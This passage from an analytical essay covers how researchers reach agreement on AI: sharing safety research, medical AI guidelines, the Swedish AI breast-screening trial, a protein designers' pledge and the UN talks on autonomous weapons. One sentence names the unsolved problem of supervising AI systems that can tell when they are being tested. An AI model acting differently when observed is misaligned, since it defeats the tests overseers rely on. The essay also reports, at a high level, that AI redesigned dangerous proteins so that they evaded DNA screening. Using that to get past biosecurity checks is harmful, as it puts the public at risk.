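But sharing safety research sometimes means giving up a large advantage, because the same research can make AI both safer and more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI on human judgements, partly to make systems do what people want. OpenAI used it on its language models in 2022, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had not been trained this way. The method was then essential to ChatGPT. A company that shared such a discovery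 today would help its competitors improve their products.

Bengio and colleagues make an exception for "sensitive intellectual property", but that exception may cover much of their own agenda. They write that doubts about the reliability and security of agents are a leading obstacle to selling them. If so, a company that solves these problems first will win customers, and has a strong reason to keep the solution to itself. Tests can be sensitive too, because a government that shares a thorough test of an AI's ability to attack networks may reveal which attacks it knows about.

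Ben Bucknall and colleagues, whose paper the contributors cite in support, are more selective. For each kind of safety research, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols were the most suitable areas for cooperation between rival states. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, also wants Chinese and American scientists to work out independent checks that do not reveal trade secrets or a model's weights. Verification seems the most promising part of the agenda because it is useful only if the other side trusts it, so neither side gains much by developing it alone.

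Even cooperation that requires little of the participants has been hard to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that in 2026 the two companies only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models, which anyone can already use. Politics can also keep scientists from meeting. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that Chinese scientific bodies shunned the 2026 NeurIPS conference after it turned away some Chinese researchers because of US sanctions. Singapore may be a better place for such an agreement than the conference Bommasani had in mind.

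### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

Bengio and colleagues also write that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods". For sexual abuse images, for example, they say the science is fairly mature and the main problem is getting companies to use it. More research, even if widely shared, would do little to prevent such incidents.

Mutual interest is also a weaker argument for using safeguards than for sharing research. A company that publishes a test gives away something it already has, but one that delays a release to run the test may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, while the whole industry shares the benefit of a better reputation. The contributors accept that developers need "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms", but they had ruled policy research out of scope. That probably helped a group that included both Huawei and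 Microsoft to agree.

Research is still essential for problems nobody knows how to solve, such as supervising systems that can tell when they are being tested. Some of these problems are becoming urgent. Several developers say their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models could help someone make biological weapons, which is close to one of the Beijing red lines.

In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). The body would also keep a register of serious incidents. The scientists argued that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent break-ins mainly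 as engineering failures.

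## Agreement on particular uses of AI: medicine, protein design and weapons

Researchers who disagree about AI as a whole may still agree about a particular use. A radiologist can test whether software helps find breast cancer without deciding whether superintelligence is near. Agreement about a single use is also easier to check, because outsiders can look at what hospitals, laboratories or armies did afterwards.

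### An early list of good uses

In 2020 Ricardo Vinuesa and nine colleagues published an early attempt in *Nature Communications* to list what AI might be good for. They went through the 169 targets of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans. They concluded that AI could help people reach 134 of the targets and could hinder progress on 59, so at least 24 targets are in both groups.

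The authors used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements, and served as the experts themselves. For each goal, one or more of them searched for published evidence that AI might affect its targets, and others reviewed the result. They counted a target if they found suitable evidence of a possible effect.

The method therefore counts possible effects without measuring their size. Software that saves one city a little electricity can add as much to the total as software that prevents a famine, so the result of 134 against 59 does not show that AI does more than twice as much good as harm. When the team repeated the count with less weight for speculative evidence, both figures fell, but the weights still did not reflect the size of an effect. Vinuesa and his colleagues also warned that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, and that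 harms may take longer to discover.

A year later Josh Cowls and three colleagues listed 108 projects that used AI for social good. They included only projects that had run for at least six months and had some documented benefit. These criteria were stricter, but a project's own report could count as documentation. They also left out projects with significant known harms, so their list cannot show how often AI projects for social good fail. Some of the UN panel's examples from 2026 are better evidence because they come from controlled trials, which are most common in medicine.

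### How 117 experts agreed on medical AI

In 2021 researchers founded the FUTURE-AI consortium to agree on how to build medical AI that patients and doctors can trust. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-year process adapted from the Delphi method. Eighteen experts from five European medical imaging projects drafted 55 recommendations. The consortium then grew to 72 members, who rated each recommendation on a scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers kept those with more than 90 per cent agreement, merged some and dropped the unpopular ones. That left 22 recommendations and 16 points of dispute.

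Further rounds of comments brought the list to 30 recommendations. The organisers invited 44 new experts, including patient advocates and regulators, to criticise it, and held four online meetings in June 2023 on the remaining disputes. By the final vote, the group had 117 members from 50 countries, and less than 5 per cent of them disagreed with any recommendation. The *BMJ* published the finished guideline as *FUTURE-AI* (2025).

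The guideline has six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Of its recommendations, 23 fall under these principles, and the other seven cover general matters such as privacy and regulation. A company selling software for reading mammograms would have to say which clinics it was for and test it on images from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. Each clinic would then check that the software worked on its own patients. The company would also measure the benefits and harms to patients, and the software would be audited regularly after release.

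The members reached agreement partly by giving up the more demanding proposals. In the first survey, they objected most to recommendations that named specific methods. They also rejected a proposal for third parties to carry out clinical evaluations, because it seemed impractical on a large scale, especially in poorer countries. That is a fair concern, but Miller's condition of social diversity gives people reason to doubt evidence from a company's own tests. The near-unanimous vote is also weak evidence of what doctors in general think, since the voters had all chosen to join a group writing such a guideline.

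The experts agreed on how developers and hospitals should find out which medical uses of AI are beneficial, but the guideline does not identify any. Agreeing on a method is more modest than listing beneficial uses and probably more useful, because the answer differs from one product to the next.

### Whether trials follow the reporting standard

Doctors can learn from a trial only if its report says what the researchers did. Since 1996 medical journals have used a checklist called CONSORT for reports of randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended it to AI. Experts rated 29 possible additions in two Delphi rounds, with 103 responses in the first and 91 in the second. In January 2020, 31 of them met for two days in Birmingham, England, to discuss 41 items, including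 some that participants had suggested. They voted anonymously, and an item needed 80 per cent support to be included. The resulting standard, CONSORT-AI, added 14 items. For example, researchers should state which version of the software they used and how they dealt with poor-quality data.

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 later trials against the full 51-item CONSORT-AI checklist. The median trial met 90 per cent of the items, but 37 of these apply to any trial, and even reports that mentioned no guideline had a median of 84 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the reports properly stated the software version, and only ten cited CONSORT-AI.

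Medical journals could make the standard binding by refusing incomplete reports, and editors from several leading journals had helped write it. Yet by May 2023, only three of the 52 journals that had published these trials required or recommended CONSORT-AI. More than half required the older CONSORT checklist, and trials in those journals met a median of 92 per cent of all items, compared with 82 per cent in other journals. One would expect this difference if requirements worked, but it could also arise because better journals attract better trials.

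The standard has also become outdated quickly. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 reports of trials that mostly tested chatbots and similar systems. Nine cited CONSORT-AI, 17 fully described the software version, and none fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality input. Ko and colleagues counted an item as reported only if every part of it was there, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

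Some items also fit chatbots badly. In 2020, the experts had in mind software that reads a scan and gives the same answer each time. A chatbot's answers depend on its settings and on hidden instructions from whoever set it up, and CONSORT-AI does not mention either. Other researchers could therefore be unable to repeat a trial that complies with the standard.

### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

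Breast screening is among the medical uses of AI with the strongest evidence. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could safely replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

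An early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference just missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that in a later analysis AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers than standard reading and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

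Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women diagnosed with them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next scheduled one. If the software helps radiologists catch dangerous tumours early, there should be fewer interval cancers.

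This result comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table also includes the detection rates from the position paper.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
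| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

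### What clinicians still dispute

Overdiagnosis is the hardest question to settle. For every 1,000 women screened, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers appeared later. Even if the drop in interval cancers is real, the programme found about seven extra cancers for each interval cancer it avoided. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

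The position paper treats the extra detection as a real benefit, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues give some further support for this view, having found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more likely to be harmless. But small invasive tumours can also be slow-growing. Later screening rounds should help settle this, since women in the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find if the benefit is real. The trial is too small and too short to show whether AI saves lives.

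Doctors also worry that radiologists will trust the software too much. In a 2023 laboratory test, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers classified 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found more cancers with the software than without it, despite any errors they made by trusting it.

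A slower loss of skill would not show up in such a trial. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it for other patients. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of them before and 22 per cent after. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain the fall, but it gives hospitals a reason to keep checking how well their doctors work without AI.

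It is also unclear how far the Swedish result applies elsewhere. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so they have no second reader for AI to replace. Screening programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but neither result came from a randomised trial. The software has also changed since the Swedish trial, which used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but it was no better at flagging the images of women who later developed interval cancers. Hospitals that buy the current version are relying on a trial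 of an older one, which is why the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines include version numbers.

Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening. Whether they should adopt it also depends on what they value. A service short of radiologists may want the software to save time, even if it prevents no deaths. A healthy woman who fears unnecessary surgery could look at the same table and prefer the old system.

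### A pledge by protein designers

Biologists use AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature, mostly for medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes, but someone could also try to design a harmful one. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting about this danger, and voluntary commitments followed. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reports that more than 90 researchers had signed when the organisers announced the commitments in Boston on 8 March 2024. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) counts 154 signatories a week later. The total later passed 170.

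Signatories must lead a research team. They include the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that year for designing proteins by computer. GeekWire reports that nobody from Google DeepMind, which makes the protein-structure program AlphaFold, was among the early signatories, though Google had published AI commitments of its own.

Much of the text is general, such as the signatories' promise to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm", quoted in UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes a commitment that is much easier to check, which is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to the industry's standard.

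The signatories focused on DNA manufacture because a protein that exists only on a computer cannot hurt anyone. To make the protein, a laboratory normally orders DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The scientists call DNA manufacture "a key biosecurity checkpoint", as quoted by The Decoder. Suppliers can therefore enforce safeguards by refusing orders, including those from customers who have not signed.

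Nobody seems to have published a check on whether the signatories buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, as they promised. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* describes a useful collection of safety statements by developers of biological AI tools, but the collection does not cover DNA orders. Most signatories probably comply, because the largest suppliers had been screening orders for years before the pledge and complying takes little effort. For the same reason, the pledge may have changed few purchases. It would matter more if it took business away from suppliers that do not screen, but no published data show that it has.

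In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign some proteins of concern so that suppliers' screening software no longer recognised them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Before publishing, they told the suppliers and government officials, and helped write software updates that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences. The paper leaves out the most sensitive details, which an independent biosecurity organisation holds and shares only with researchers it approves.

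Software can be repaired, so the protein team had an easier task than the bird flu researchers of 2011, whose more transmissible virus could not be recalled if it escaped. The team's approach also suits the 2024 pledge, which refers to the industry's standard without specifying its content, so the pledge becomes stronger as suppliers improve their screening, and nobody has to sign again. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which reports on a follow-up meeting in January 2025, recommends screening that still works on AI-designed sequences.

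### Researchers against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter warned of an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they could become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. Several thousand researchers eventually signed, including Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

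In July 2018 the institute followed this request for government action with a pledge that restricted the signatories themselves. About 2,400 people and more than 160 organisations, including DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Survey results are consistent with the signatures. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents objected much less to other military uses, such as logistics.

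The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is among the dissenters. He has long argued that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not shoot out of fear or revenge. If he is right, a permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths. His argument depends on machines being able to tell civilians from fighters in the confusion of battle, and nobody has shown publicly that they can do so reliably.

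The pledge is hard to check, and some related promises have weakened. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google said it would not build AI for weapons. It dropped this promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed both the letter and the pledge, was one of two executives who announced the change in a blog post. A promise offers little protection if a company can withdraw it this easily, though the change does not show that Google or DeepMind has worked on lethal autonomous weapons.

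### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite an earlier success, the October 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed to the ban before armies had put these weapons into general use. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons.

Experts helped bring about the ban on blinding laser weapons. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye doctors, laser specialists and military lawyers, who established that the injuries would be untreatable. The United States had opposed a ban and was developing lasers that could have blinded people, but it changed its position in 1995.

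The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because armies gave up little. They could keep lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. Soldiers already had other weapons for stopping an enemy. The definition was also fairly clear, since it covered only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

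Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted a final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news article. The report sets out elements for a possible agreement but leaves open whether the agreement would be legally binding. Leaving this open probably made consensus possible, much as vague wording had helped at the Cairo population conference.

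The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to finish a treaty within a year. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

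The meeting ended early on 21 November, after an all-night session, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that governments agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will write it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had agreed only to keep talking.

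### Why researchers' agreement has not produced a treaty

The most obvious obstacle is that the convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. Even if each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 per cent. Human Rights Watch accuses some governments of using the rule to block progress. In October, a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour.

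But governments banned blinding lasers under the same rule. The larger difference is that autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies. A drone that finds its own target can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. It can also react faster than a human operator, and one soldier can launch many such drones. A government that gave up these weapons would worry that its enemies had kept them. Autonomous weapons are also closer to practical use than mirror life, which nobody can yet make, and activists say armies have already used some in combat.

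A ban would also be harder to define and verify. For decades, some warships have had automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could, and few people want to outlaw those. A drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that does not by only a few lines of software, which an inspector could not see from outside and an army could change after the inspection. Many governments and campaigners therefore favour banning only some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, and restricting the rest.

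AI researchers have little power to prevent the development of AI weapons by refusing to work on them. In 1974 biologists could stop the experiments that worried them by not doing them. But even if nine in ten AI researchers refused to build weapons, the rest could probably supply what armies want, because armies need only a small number of willing engineers and much of the technology comes from civilian work on cameras, navigation and image recognition. Researchers' views also don't settle for governments whether to use these weapons, since how to weigh civilian lives against military advantage is a political and moral decision.

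Supportive governments could write a treaty without the others. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after talks under the same convention disappointed them. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Many countries that joined destroyed their stockpiles, and the landmine treaty discouraged even some countries that stayed out from using mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Countries that gave up autonomous weapons while Russia kept them would have the same fear.
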